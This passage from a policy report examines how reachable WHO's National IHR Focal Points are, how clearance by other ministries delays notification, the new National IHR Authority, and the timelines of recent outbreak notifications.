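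All of these percentages leave out the offices that did not take part. Two accounts of the first exercise show the effect. Li and Li report that 70% of focal points were accessible by email in 2008, while Goddard and colleagues report 83%. Both count the same 19 offices as accessible, but Li and Li divided by the 27 that WHO had invited, and Goddard and colleagues by the 23 that took part.

In 2024 it makes little difference whether results are measured against participants or against everyone invited, because only two of the 37 did not take part. Measured against all 37, the results are 95% for email and the conference call, 57% for the telephone, 54% for notification, 84% for information for the site and 62% for contact with other sectors. In 2022, when 13 were absent, counting them lowers the telephone result from 50% to 32%. The gap is largest in 2019, when email worked for all 14 participants,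 but they were only 38% of those invited.

An office could miss an exercise and still be reachable. At least five countries missed the 2019 exercise because they were responding to real measles outbreaks. The percentages of invited states are therefore a lower bound on the share of offices WHO could have reached, and the percentages of participants are probably closer to an upper bound. For email, the participants' figure is almost certain to be high, because an office that never read its messages would be unlikely to have joined the exercise.

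### Twenty calls in one night

A mean of 64% is a bigger problem when WHO has to call many countries at once than when it makes a single call. For example, passengers from one infected flight may have travelled on to twenty countries. If each office has a 64% chance of answering, WHO would reach about 13 of the twenty and miss seven. The chance that all twenty would answer is 0.64²⁰, or about 1 in 7,500.

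Additional phone numbers help a great deal if they fail independently. If each line had a 64% chance of being answered and each office had three lines, as in PAHO's template, only about 5% of offices would miss all three calls. In practice the lines do not fail independently, because the whole list may be out of date or all three officials may be at the same conference. The 64% may also already include second attempts, because the organisers counted an office as reached if any of its numbers worked.

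Email would work about as well as the telephone in the first hour. If the twenty offices answered as quickly as those in the Americas did in December 2024, about 14 would reply within an hour and 18 within a day.

### An exercise and a surprise call

The invited offices know in advance about Exercise Crystal, so they can make sure that someone is at the desk. They can even guess the date, since the exercise tends to fall in early December. It took place on 4 and 5 December in 2018, and WHO's calendar lists the same dates for 2019. According to WHO, Indonesia and 30 other countries and areas took part in the most recent round on 3 December 2025. South-East Asia's equivalent was held during office hours, from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Indian time (WHO, 2025).

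The scoring is also lenient. Exercise Crystal is partly meant to check the contact details that governments have registered with WHO, but an office also passed if the organisers reached it through other details it had given them. In a real emergency, the official on duty at WHO may have only the registered details. The telephone result of 64% is therefore more likely to overstate how reachable the offices are than to understate it.

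WHO would have some help in a real emergency that it lacks in an exercise. Many governments would already be on alert from the news, and staff in WHO's country offices could go to the ministry in person. Such a visit is a substitute for a focal point that does not answer, and it is not possible in countries without a WHO office. To find out how many focal points meet the requirement themselves, WHO would have to call the registered numbers at night without warning.

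## Who may authorise a message to WHO

The Regulations list the focal point's tasks, but each government decides how much the office may do on its own. A duty officer who answers WHO's call at night may therefore need other officials' permission before replying. Even an office with enough staff and clear information about an outbreak can miss the deadline because its draft is awaiting approval in another ministry.

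### Four powers that national law decides

To do its job without waiting for others, a focal point would need four powers:

- to demand information from other agencies;
- to judge whether an event meets the criteria for notification;
- to send a message without anyone's approval;
- to reach ministers directly.

Article 4 gives the National IHR Focal Point the job of sending urgent communications to WHO "on behalf of the State Party concerned" and exchanging information with other departments, but not the power to authorise those communications. Article 6 likewise places the duty to notify on the state, which must do so "by way of the National IHR Focal Point". The office may therefore not be free to send a notification on its own authority, even though every notification must pass through it.

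| Power | What the Regulations provide | How some governments have arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | The focal point combines what other departments report. Article 4 gives it no means of making them report. | Australia's states and territories decide what to tell the focal point and when. |
| Judging the event | The duty to assess falls on the state as a whole. | The British focal point's own agency leads. In Germany, an institute under another ministry coordinates the work on communicable diseases. |
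| Sending the message | Notifications go through the focal point. Article 4 does not settle who approves them. | In the United Kingdom the health ministry approves them. In the United States a senior official inside the focal point does. |
| Reaching ministers | Article 4 has no provision on this. | The American focal point includes an operations centre that already briefs the health department's leaders. |

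A government can grant one of these powers without the others. An office that is allowed to judge events and send messages, but cannot demand information, may have nothing to send. An office that has the information and expertise but needs permission to send can only draft messages for someone else to release. Access to ministers can partly make up for the lack of the other three powers, because a minister can order a department to reply or can approve a draft over the telephone.

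The duty to notify WHO belongs to the state, so the state is late whichever office held up the draft notification. A trade ministry official who leaves the draft unread over a weekend can put the country in breach of the Regulations, even though the official has no personal duty under them and may never have heard of them.

### What happens to a draft

WHO expected other officials to approve messages, and in its 2006 guide it asked only that governments make the procedure fast enough to meet the time limits. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of clearance in practice. It draws on 25 in-depth interviews with focal points, which the team conducted at WHO's request shortly before COVID-19. The same team drew the themes for its 2019 survey from these interviews.

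Many focal points said they needed approval from one or more authorities outside the health sector before they could notify WHO. Some ministries check whether the information and documents are accurate, while others consider what harm the notification might do. Focal points repeatedly described this scrutiny as a difficulty, and many of the officials who do it do not know the Regulations.

Wilson and colleagues do not name the ministries or say how long each one takes, but an invented example shows how consulting them can delay a message. Suppose a laboratory traces a cluster of severe poisonings to shellfish that the country exports. Specialists conclude that the event is notifiable, and the focal point drafts a message. The fisheries ministry wants to check the list of affected farms, the trade ministry wants to estimate the effect on exports, the foreign ministry wants to warn its embassies,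 and the health minister's office wants to see the final text. If each takes six hours, reading the draft one after another uses up the full 24 hours that Article 6 allows, while reading it at the same time takes only six.

Both calculations assume that somebody in each ministry is working on Friday night. The Regulations do not require a fisheries ministry to be accessible at all times. If one approving official goes home at 4 p.m. on Friday and returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the draft waits 65 hours. A government gains little from paying for round-the-clock cover at the focal point if the people who clear the messages keep office hours.

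Gathering facts can add to the delay before there is a draft to clear. The focal point needs information from other departments, and more than 10% of respondents to the survey by Packer and colleagues did not think their country had procedures for communicating with those departments in time. Changes to the text can also restart the clearance process. If the foreign ministry rewrites a sentence about the farms, the fisheries ministry may want to read it again.

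Clearance also makes it less clear when the deadline falls. The 24 hours begin when the national authorities have assessed the event, so any clearance after that uses up part of them. But a government can treat the fisheries ministry's check of the facts as part of the assessment, for which the Regulations allow 48 hours. A message that would have been late then counts as on time, though it is sent no sooner. It is harder to justify including the trade ministry's estimate in the assessment, because it concerns the consequences of telling WHO rather than the event. Two states with the same delay can therefore report different results, depending on when each considers its assessment finished.

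### How many focal points need clearance

In the survey, over 35% of respondents said officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications to WHO. Another 15% had never reported an event and did not say whether they would need clearance. Excluding that 15%, the share needing clearance rises to at least 41%.

That figure probably understates how common clearance is, because the question covered only approval by officials in other ministries and agencies. Most of the responding states had placed their focal point inside the health ministry, and a focal point that needs its own minister's signature could truthfully answer that no other ministry had to approve its messages. The survey does not show how many focal points can send a notification without anyone's approval.

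Packer and colleagues also asked respondents how much each of 11 factors affected the timely notification of an event. Lack of authority to notify WHO mattered to 41%, and political challenges mattered to the same share. These ratings do not show how many offices lacked legal authority or how much time any of them lost. The published results also do not show whether the offices that needed clearance were the ones that cited a lack of authority. Some offices may get clearance quickly and see no problem with it, while others may have the legal right to send a message but hesitate to use it without a minister's backing.

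Clearance takes longer if the people who give it do not understand what they are reading. As described earlier, only 55% of respondents thought that most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to involve the focal point. But 72% of the respondents who had notified WHO of an event were mostly or completely satisfied with their government's support in responding to the latest one. So for many focal points, the rest of the government is slow or poorly informed but not obstructive.

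The interviews support this reading. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that states intentionally failed to comply with the Regulations. This finding deserves some weight because the interviewees spoke freely about other failings, including offices that WHO could not always reach. Still, officials have good reason not to tell researchers working for WHO that their government concealed an outbreak. A focal point also may not know why a draft came back late. If a trade ministry holds a message until the export season ends, the focal point may see only a slow reply. In the survey, 5% of respondents said that they had at some time decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The interviews make it unlikely that concealment is the usual reason for delay, but they cannot rule it out in particular cases.

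### Whether other ministries should approve messages

Governments have sensible reasons to let other ministries read a notification before it goes to WHO. One is that a health ministry may know little about a radiation leak or a contaminated shipment, and the agency that does know can catch mistakes. Compulsory clearance would force focal points to contact other sectors, which about half of the participants in WHO's 2023 exercise with a radiological scenario did not do.

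Trade is another. If a focal point wrongly reports that an export is contaminated, fishermen and farmers lose income, and ministers must explain the mistake to them. Officials who will have to deal with closed borders can reasonably expect to hear about the message before foreign buyers do.

A notification is made on behalf of the whole state, and clearance gives ministries a chance to agree on it first. If the health ministry reports an outbreak and the agriculture ministry denies it the next morning, WHO has two official accounts and other governments may trust neither. A superior's signature also protects the duty officer, who then does not have to defend the decision alone if it later looks wrong.

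The accuracy argument is weaker than it first appears because the first message need not be complete. Article 6 requires the state to keep sending details after it notifies WHO, so it can correct early figures in later reports. If officials know too little to notify, the state can consult WHO under Article 8. Also, an official who does not know the Regulations can check the number of affected farms but is poorly placed to assess the event against the four questions in Annex 2.

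The trade argument conflicts with the Regulations. One of the four questions in Annex 2 is whether the event could well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade, and a yes counts in favour of notification. None of the questions is about whether notifying would hurt the country that notifies. A trade ministry that expects import bans therefore has a reason to send the draft rather than hold it back.

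Ministries can agree on a position and speak with one voice without each having a veto. The focal point could send its draft to the trade and foreign ministries at the same time as it sends the message to WHO, so that they can prepare. They would have less influence over the text, but would still hear before the public does.

The two kinds of check therefore need different rules. A check of the facts can improve the message, and it does little harm if officials on call carry it out within a short time limit. The check for adverse effects gives a veto to the people with the most reason to delay, on grounds that the Regulations do not recognise. Neither the interviews nor the survey compared focal points under different clearance rules, so they do not show how much time changing the rules would save. Abolishing the formal veto might also achieve less than expected, because where ministers punish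 officials for unwelcome news, a focal point with full legal authority will probably still telephone for permission first.

### Agreements and statutes

The focal points that Wilson and colleagues interviewed accepted that these problems came from their own governments' structures and hierarchies, but they still wanted WHO's help. They wanted to know how to work without legal authority over other sectors, how to get other ministries' approval faster, and what to do when political and economic interests compete with the duty to report. The paper suggests that WHO collect examples of memoranda of understanding, agreements between ministries and enabling legislation, and evidence of how well each has worked. WHO has to be careful, because a government may see it as interference if WHO advises on which of its ministries should defer to which.

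The British protocol obliges each territory's lead health agency to discuss relevant incidents with the focal point, which gives the focal point better access to information. The focal point still needs the health ministry's approval to send a message to WHO. But the protocol names the ministry as the approver and makes its approval part of a 24-hour procedure, so the focal point knows in advance whom to ask and by when.

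Germany designated its focal point in a 2007 act, which also required it to work with other authorities. An act of parliament gives the office a standing that a letter between ministries cannot, and a new minister cannot quietly withdraw it. However, requiring a focal point to cooperate with other authorities is weaker than requiring them to answer it within a fixed time. If legislation only names the office, it can leave unsettled who has the power to send messages to WHO.

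Agreements are quicker to make than statutes, because ministries can sign them without going to parliament, and easier to revise after an exercise exposes a fault. But they depend on the signatories' goodwill. A statute can bind agencies that would never have signed an agreement, including regional ones if the constitution allows it, but passing one takes time that a government must be willing to spend. A country can also use both, with a law that obliges agencies to answer the focal point and an agreement under it that lists telephone numbers and response times.

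WHO offers governments a toolkit for putting the Regulations into national law, but 23% of survey respondents did not know it existed. Most of those who had used it found it somewhat useful at best. Packer and colleagues do not report why, but interviewees complained that WHO's materials in general were too broad for specific situations. A focal point that wants the trade ministry to answer at night needs an example of a legal clause that has worked in a similar government.

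### What four review committees found

After each major test of the Regulations, WHO has convened a committee of outside experts to review them. Four of these committees have commented on the focal points' position, and Packer and colleagues summarise what the first three wrote.

The 2011 committee that examined the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic saw signs that focal points were "not yet a timely source of initial, early information on events" and that some countries appeared to set a high threshold for notification. Too little authority could explain these observations, but so could weak laboratories or a lack of training.

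In 2015 a committee that was considering whether to give states more time to build up their health capacities identified the focal points' insufficient authority and capacity as one of the main obstacles to carrying out the Regulations. In 2016 the committee on the West African Ebola epidemic found that many focal points lacked the authority, capacity, training and resources for urgent communications. It also found that senior officials knew little about the focal point's role, which matters for clearance because those officials approve the drafts.

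In January 2021 the chair of the committee on COVID-19 told WHO's Executive Board that the focal points' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification", and that states should empower them further, through legislation where necessary. He also pointed out that much of the work the Regulations require, such as coordinating ministries before an emergency, lies outside the focal point's narrow mandate. *Considerations for the Establishment of National IHR Authorities* (Resolve to Save Lives, 2025) sets out the two recommendations on this subject in the committee's final report of April 2021. States should give their focal points enough seniority and authority to deal with every relevant sector in a crisis, and they should also have a national authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations as a whole.

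Over ten years, four committees moved from describing late reports to blaming a lack of authority, and then to proposing a new institution. Their agreement is good evidence that the problem is real and widespread, but weaker evidence that nothing improved in the meantime, because they did not measure the same thing each time. The committees had no power over national law and could only recommend that governments strengthen their focal points, so governments could ignore the advice in both 2015 and 2021.

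### The National IHR Authority

Member states took up the second of the 2021 recommendations more fully than the first. Switzerland proposed a national authority in September 2022. According to the negotiators' records, they wanted it to coordinate different sectors and bring health matters to the highest levels of government. The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces them with the changes marked, including the added definition of a National IHR Authority. The definition gives the Authority the single task of coordinating how the state carries out the Regulations.

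By the time the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, 11 states had rejected them and two had entered reservations, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, an article for the advocacy organisation Third World Network. WHO staff later counted 13 states that the amendments do not bind. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025. Kennedy and Rubio (2025), in *United States Rejection of 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, presented the decision as fulfilling a promise to "fight for Americans in the international system". Ramakrishnan notes that WHO's reports to the World Health Assembly in May 2026 did not explain the states' reasons, so the reports give no indication that any state objected to the Authority in particular. A state that rejected the amendments has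 no duty to name an Authority, even if it does not object to the idea.

WHO told the other states to adapt their laws and administrative rules by the date of entry into force. Those that could not had to send the Director-General a formal declaration and ask for 12 more months, which ended on 19 September 2026. Ramakrishnan counts eight declarations about the amendments but does not say how many asked for extra time or how many states have named an Authority. The United Kingdom has named one, and on paper nearly every bound state should have. Even once WHO publishes a figure, it should be read with caution, because almost every state had designated a focal point by 2012 and some of those offices did not work.

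Resolve to Save Lives, which advises governments on public health law, distinguishes the Authority's role from the focal point's as follows.

| | National IHR Authority | Focal point |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Coordinating how all parts of the state carry out the Regulations | Serving as the official channel between the state and WHO |
| Contacts at home | Every institution that helps to carry out the Regulations, at national and lower levels | Institutions that detect and respond to health events |
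| Contacts abroad | WHO's IHR secretariat and the World Health Assembly | The WHO contact points |
| What it needs | Data on implementation in every sector, and authority to coordinate planning and reporting | Data on events, and the capacity to send WHO urgent information |
| Level | Political and strategic | Technical and operational |

The organisation also expects the Authority to monitor budgets, submit the state's annual assessment of its own health capacities to WHO, and influence decisions on measures such as travel restrictions. The Authority would not carry out the Regulations itself. Most of this is advice, because the definition only requires the Authority to coordinate.

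### Whether the Authority strengthens the focal point

An Authority with political standing could help with three of the four powers. It could persuade or instruct other ministries to share information with the focal point. It could decide in advance which agency judges which kind of event. And if it sits near the head of government, it gives the focal point access to ministers that a small office in the health ministry may lack.

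Resolve to Save Lives lists insufficient domestic authority to report events among the reasons for the reform. In its comparison of the two bodies, however, it requires only that the focal point have the "capacity" to share urgent information, and uses the word "authority" for the National IHR Authority instead. The Regulations' definition of the Authority does not mention notifications. A state can therefore name an Authority and meet its new obligation in full without removing any existing approval requirement for messages to WHO.

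The Authority might even add an approval. A body responsible for the whole of the Regulations, with influence over travel and trade measures, will want to see a notification before WHO does. Suppose that three ministries must approve each draft, that each has a 90% chance of answering in time, and that their delays are unrelated. The chance that all three answer in time is 0.9³, or 73%. If the Authority becomes a fourth, equally prompt approver, the chance falls to 66%. If it instead approves on behalf of all three, the chance is 90%. The Authority can therefore make notification faster or slower, depending on whether its approval replaces the existing ones or is added to them.

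Combining the two roles in one body removes the risk of an extra handover. When Switzerland made its proposal, it explained that states would not necessarily need a new institution, because the designated authority could take on political responsibilities in addition to the focal point's technical ones. But a second title does not by itself make a technical office influential. The British agency holds both roles and still needs the health ministry's approval. One body is probably still the better choice for a small state, which may have too few qualified people for two.

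If the Authority and the Focal Point are separate bodies, how well the Authority can handle clearance depends largely on what kind of body it is. Resolve to Save Lives suggests that governments build on committees that already bring several ministries together. Such a committee is well suited to agreeing on clearance rules, since the ministries that now check drafts are likely to be members. However, a committee that meets once a month is badly suited to applying those rules, because it cannot approve urgent messages at short notice.

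The legal instrument that creates the Authority is the best opportunity to settle who may authorise a notification. A separate decree is quicker to adopt, while a wider reform of public health law can also deal with money, staff and formal powers. Resolve to Save Lives thinks a signature from the head of government may help the Authority overcome resistance in other ministries, and it advises governments to check the draft against the weaknesses that earlier evaluations found. The most valuable clause for the focal point would name the one official who must approve a notification, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and let the focal point send the message if neither replies within a few hours.

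In the resolution that adopted the amendments, the World Health Assembly decided to review how the amended Regulations are working at its eightieth session, due in 2027. The review will give governments a chance to compare results. A count of the states that have named an Authority would be easy to produce but would show little about how messages are cleared. To learn that, WHO would need to ask each focal point when it finished a draft, when it sent the message, and who had to approve it in between.

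## What focal points report, and how fast

WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a series of public reports, often gives the day a laboratory confirmed a disease and the day the government told WHO. The 24-hour limit for notification starts at the end of the official assessment, not on either of those days, and people outside the government rarely learn when the assessment ended.

### Nipah virus in West Bengal

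Two nurses from Barasat, in the Indian state of West Bengal, fell ill in late December 2025 and entered hospital in early January, according to The San Pedro Sun (2026), a newspaper in Belize. They had Nipah, a virus that fruit bats carry and that kills 40% to 75% of the people who catch it. The last two dates in the table come from WHO's *Nipah virus infection* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Time limit that applied |
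|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | The nurses fell ill. | None yet |
| Early January 2026 | They entered hospital. | Local staff had to report "immediately", with no limit in hours |
| 13 January | The National Institute of Virology in Pune confirmed Nipah. | 48 hours for the national authorities to assess the event, once they had the report |
| Unknown | Officials finished their assessment. | 24 hours to notify WHO |
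| 26 January | The focal point notified WHO. | Met if the assessment ended on 25 or 26 January |

If officials finished on one of those two days, India met the 24-hour limit about four weeks after the nurses fell ill.

The 48-hour limit for the assessment is harder to reconcile with these dates. The institute in Pune is a national laboratory. If its result reached the national authorities on 13 January, they had until 15 January to assess it and until 16 January to notify WHO, so the notification came ten days late. Officials could reply that they could not judge the risk of spread until they had tested the nurses' contacts, more than 190 people, who were all negative. But India could have consulted WHO in the meantime, and may have done so without the consultation becoming public.

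Bangladesh took five days over the same step. A patient in Rajshahi Division fell ill on 21 January 2026, a laboratory confirmed Nipah on 29 January, and the focal point notified WHO on 3 February, according to *Nipah virus infection* (2026), the public health network EMPHNET's copy of the outbreak report. WHO says it supported the submission of the official notification.

WHO also reports on outbreaks it hears about in other ways. WHO's *Nipah virus infection* (2025) cites state government press releases as its source for four cases in Kerala, another Indian state. India's focal point may have notified WHO as well, but using outbreak reports to count notifications would probably give too high a number.

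### H7N9 influenza in China

Li and Li report that a laboratory confirmed the first human infection with H7N9, a bird flu virus, on 31 March 2013, and that China notified WHO the next day. WHO posted the news on the Event Information Site the same day it was notified.

The case shows how fast the last step can go for a disease that states must always report. Li and Li do not say when the first patients fell ill, so it is unclear how quickly doctors recognised that their patients had something new. China then reported new cases to WHO daily during the first season of the epidemic, and weekly or monthly in later seasons.

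### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 began in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where armed conflict restricts the movement of health workers. Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, caused the epidemic, and there is no licensed vaccine for it. WHO published two detailed accounts of the first weeks, an outbreak report (WHO, 2026) and a risk assessment, *Bundibugyo virus disease, DRC (with exportation to Uganda)* (2026). They agree on the outline but differ on some dates.

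The first known patient was a health worker. According to the outbreak report, the patient's symptoms began on 24 April, but the risk assessment gives that as the date of death. There were probably earlier cases, since investigators later searched the period from 15 April to 13 May and found 246 suspected cases. WHO's country office first noticed the outbreak on 5 May, through social media posts about deaths in a gold-mining area.

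A provincial laboratory then tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola test, and all were negative. The national laboratory in Kinshasa retested them and found a virus of the Ebola group in eight. According to the risk assessment, the country's public health emergency operations centre notified WHO of these eight cases on 14 May. The outbreak report gives both 14 May and 15 May as the date of confirmation. The government declared an outbreak on 15 May.

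Uganda's first patient, a man from Ituri, entered a hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. The hospital took a sample on the day he arrived. A laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May, and the health ministry reported the case that day.

On 16 May the Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern. The outbreak report announcing the decision says that WHO was "following up" with both countries' focal points "on the official IHR notification", but doesn't explain what was missing. Most likely, both governments had told WHO what it needed to know, and the formal messages through the focal points were still incomplete or on their way. WHO evidently declared the emergency without waiting for them. Neither account dates the formal notifications. The governments informed WHO on 14 and 15 May, but their focal points may have notified it on different dates.

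The table compares these five cases.

| Event | From first known illness to laboratory confirmation | From confirmation to telling WHO |
|---|---|---|
| H7N9, China, 2013 | Unknown | 1 day |
| Nipah, India, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | 13 days |
| Nipah, Bangladesh, 2026 | 8 days | 5 days |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026 | About 20 days | Same day |
| Ebola, Uganda, 2026 | At least 4 days | Same day |

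In the Congolese case, almost all the delay came before the government had a diagnosis, and the 24-hour limit did not affect it. WHO attributes the delay to several causes, including doctors who did not suspect Ebola and authorities who were slow to verify the first signal. A faster focal point might have sped up the verification, but it would not have helped with a test that missed the virus. In India, the government took nearly as long to tell WHO as the health system had taken to identify the disease. Five events with published dates are too few to say which pattern is more common.

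Other governments had to report cases as patients travelled. France notified WHO of a case on 24 June, according to Outbreak News Today's *Congo Ebola outbreak* (2026). Germany notified WHO of another on 13 July, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). WHO learned of a case in Kenya on 5 October, the day the patient died. By 6 October, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

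### How fast focal points think they are

The best available source for a wider view of speed is the 2019 survey by Packer and colleagues, in which focal points estimated how quickly they notified WHO. Of the respondents, 69% said they usually did so within 24 to 48 hours of determining that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they needed 48 to 72 hours. The article does not account for the other 3%.

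These answer categories don't match the 24-hour rule. An office that takes 20 hours meets the limit and one that takes 30 hours misses it, yet both could have chosen "24 to 48 hours". Taken literally, that answer would exclude every office that was on time, which most respondents can hardly have meant. The 69% therefore doesn't measure how many offices complied or how many were late.

The 28% is more informative, because these offices said they usually missed the limit by at least a day. Some may have misread the question, though, and included the time for assessment, in which case they could still have been on time. The limits are easy to confuse. *Countries don't report disease outbreaks soon enough*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, says that states must report an outbreak within 48 hours of the event, which is not what the Regulations require.

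The same article quotes WHO as saying in 2020 that "substantial delays have persisted" both in notification and in replies to requests for verification. In its report for 2023, WHO wrote that delays in both "continued to be observed," without calling them substantial. Neither statement includes the number of late messages or a typical delay, so it is impossible to tell whether notification became faster or slower in between.

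WHO and the focal points may both be right. Respondents counted from the moment they decided that an event was notifiable. WHO knows only when the message arrived, and if it had already read about the outbreak in a newspaper, a message sent 24 hours after that decision may look three weeks late.

### What makes focal points hesitate

Lack of authority was one of 11 factors that Packer and colleagues asked respondents to rate. The table ranks ten of them by the share of respondents who said the factor affected timely notification.

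| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| How WHO would use the information, for example by passing it to other countries | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's public image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
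| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance | 31% |

Worries about what happens after the focal point sends a report rank above shortages of money and staff. A government could double the focal point's budget without reducing those worries.

Trade ranks surprisingly low, given that fear of economic losses was a main reason governments kept quiet under the old Regulations. The ranking probably understates its influence. An official who ticks the first answer, worried that WHO will pass a report to other countries, may be thinking of the import bans that could follow. It is also easier for officials to tell researchers working for WHO that they doubt WHO's discretion than that their own government puts exports first.

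Almost all respondents (96%) said they knew how to reach their WHO contact point, and just as many felt they had the expertise to discuss an event with it. Most of the uncertainty over how to report must therefore have another source, perhaps deciding whether an event qualifies or what the message should contain. The four questions of Annex 2 leave room for disagreement. Talwar and Kirk cite a 2011 study in which focal points assessed invented events and did not always agree with each other, or with a panel of experts, on which ones to notify.

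Not all offices rely on the four questions. In the survey, 76% said they had based their decisions to notify mostly or completely on Annex 2. Another 12% had used it only in part, had not used it or were unsure, and 13% had never notified WHO. The few respondents who had decided against notifying a possible emergency gave mostly practical reasons. One called the event "a local outbreak with no risk of international spread", another had applied the four questions too late, and a third respondent said the infected people had already gone home and could not be traced.

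### What WHO does with a notification

A focal point's notification is confidential only temporarily. According to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* (Lata, Duque and colleagues, 2024), confidentiality can end if an emergency is declared, international spread is confirmed, control measures are unlikely to stop the disease from crossing borders, the affected state cannot contain it alone, or the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures. Much of this is a matter of judgement, so a focal point cannot know beforehand how long its notification will stay confidential.

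WHO posts the information on the Event Information Site once it is allowed to share it. Each posting should help other governments respond to the risk or prevent something similar at home. By the end of 2023, countries had named 1,067 users of the site, an average of five to six per State Party. WHO reports that it posted 87 updates that year on 47 events in individual countries. A third of the updates (29) were about influenza, mostly avian or other animal viruses. Seven were about measles, six about Marburg virus disease and four about cholera. WHO also posted 44 announcements, on subjects such as medical products and the extra health measures governments had imposed during outbreaks.

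A focal point that reads everything on the site therefore learns of about one new national event a week. If WHO considers only 47 events a year worth telling every government about, most of what focal points send and receive must be of narrower interest.

WHO also varies in how quickly it posts updates after a focal point reports them. For H7N9 updates from China, Li and Li give a median of 1.62 days between report and posting, with 62 of 177 updates posted on the same day. (They count 166 updates elsewhere in the paper.)

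After posting an event on the site, WHO may also inform the public if news of it is already out and people need a reliable account. Its staff usually draft the outbreak report from the posting, leaving out some of what the government shared, and have epidemiologists and communications experts check it. WHO may tell the affected state that a report is coming. Lata and colleagues, most of whom work for WHO, describe this as a way to balance speed and accuracy. The state's government does not clear the text, which may concern a focal point that worries about its country's image.

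### Ten years of email in the Western Pacific

Notifications and postings are the visible part of a focal point's work. The fullest record of the rest is the mailbox of the WHO contact point in Manila. Li and Li, both staff of the WHO regional office there, analysed its emails from September 2006, when the mailbox opened, to January 2017. After removing duplicates, they had 34,438 emails. They read those from focal points, outside partners and other WHO contact points, noted the disease, the countries and the date, and assigned each event to one article of the Regulations. They counted a country's first case of a new influenza virus as an event and later cases as updates.

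Half of the 21,186 emails the mailbox received came from WHO staff outside the contact points, and only 27% came from states in the region. About one email in 12 was part of an exercise.

| Kind of exchange | Events in the archive |
|---|---|
| Communication between countries | 273 |
| Notification of a possible emergency | 89 |
| Information on diseases or disasters that might matter abroad but did not qualify | 27 |
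| Consultation with WHO | 14 |
| Report of a risk outside the state's own territory | 5 |

Every State Party in the region except Tuvalu sent at least one notification. Nearly half of the 89 notifications concerned new influenza viruses, including 32 about the 2009 pandemic. Another 11 concerned Zika, and one reported a nuclear accident that followed an earthquake.

The region's 27 States Parties sent 89 notifications in just over ten years, or about one per state every three years. Without the 2009 pandemic, when nearly every government reported the same virus, the rate is one every five years. Because focal point staff change so often, in many countries the official who sends the next notification will never have sent one before.

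Messages between countries were three times as common. In 237 of the 273 events, a focal point volunteered information to another, most often about a patient who had caught a disease in one country and fallen ill in the other (135 events) or about people a patient might have infected on the way (71). In the remaining 36, a focal point asked for information, usually because of a media report or a posting on the Event Information Site. The most frequent subject was tuberculosis (53 events), followed by measles (29) and chlamydia (16). Few of these cases could have become an international emergency, but a focal point that hears about a tuberculosis patient on a flight can arrange for doctors to examine the passengers in neighbouring seats.

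Some emails from 2010 or 2011 are missing from the archive, and the paper gives two different periods for the loss. WHO staff did not systematically keep the emails they sent. Focal points did not always copy in the WHO contact point when they wrote to each other, so 273 is a minimum. Several articles can fit the same event, and Li and Li had to choose between them. More important, the archive cannot show how many events states failed to notify. Except for H7N9, the paper also does not report how long notifications took to arrive.

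### Australia's log

Records kept by Australia's focal point suggest how many events were missing from the Manila mailbox. Its staff enter the events reported to it in an incident management system, where Talwar and Kirk found 967 entries from between 2014 and 2023. They removed two collective entries for COVID-19 and mpox, six events of unknown origin and eight entries that were not notifications, which left 951, or nearly two a week.

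Almost two-thirds of these (611) came from outside Australia or concerned flights and ships arriving from abroad. Australia's focal point logged more than twice as many international events in ten years as the regional contact point did from all countries together over a different ten-year period. The two counts also define an event differently, and Australia receives more travellers than most countries in the region, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most exchanges between focal points never pass through WHO.

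Tuberculosis, legionellosis (a lung infection that people catch from contaminated water) and measles were by far the most common events, both within Australia and abroad. Of the 340 events reported from within Australia, 112 were tuberculosis, 69 were legionellosis and 53 were measles. Talwar and Kirk attribute this to travellers who fall ill and to the focal point's help in tracing the people they met. The number of events depends heavily on travel. The focal point recorded 171 events in 2020 and only 19 in 2021, when Australia's borders were largely closed.

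The log is long but contains little information about performance. It records when the focal point heard of an event, but does not consistently record when the event began, when it was detected or when the response started. Talwar and Kirk therefore could not test Australia against the 7-1-7 target, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify public health authorities within one day and start its response within another seven. They also could not tell which events the focal point had reported to WHO, or why it had informed some countries of an event and not others. If a well-funded office with a dedicated system lacks this information, few other focal points are likely to have it.

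### Whether routine use keeps the channel ready

Li and Li argue that contact in "peaceful times", between emergencies, builds the capacity, confidence and trust that governments need to share information during one. This is plausible, because an office that writes to its neighbours every week will soon notice when an email address stops working. Its staff know whom to write to and what a useful message contains. They may also find it easier to report something embarrassing to someone at WHO who has treated them fairly before. About three-quarters of the focal points in the 2019 survey sometimes or often contacted their counterparts abroad.

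The evidence for the argument is thinner. Li and Li point to timely communication during the 2009 pandemic, the Zika epidemic and outbreaks of Middle East respiratory syndrome, and to exercises in which more and more focal points managed to send a notification. Governments hiring better staff could also explain both. Li and Li did not compare busy focal points with quiet ones. Even if busy ones were faster, the reason could be that rich countries with many travellers have both more routine messages and better laboratories.

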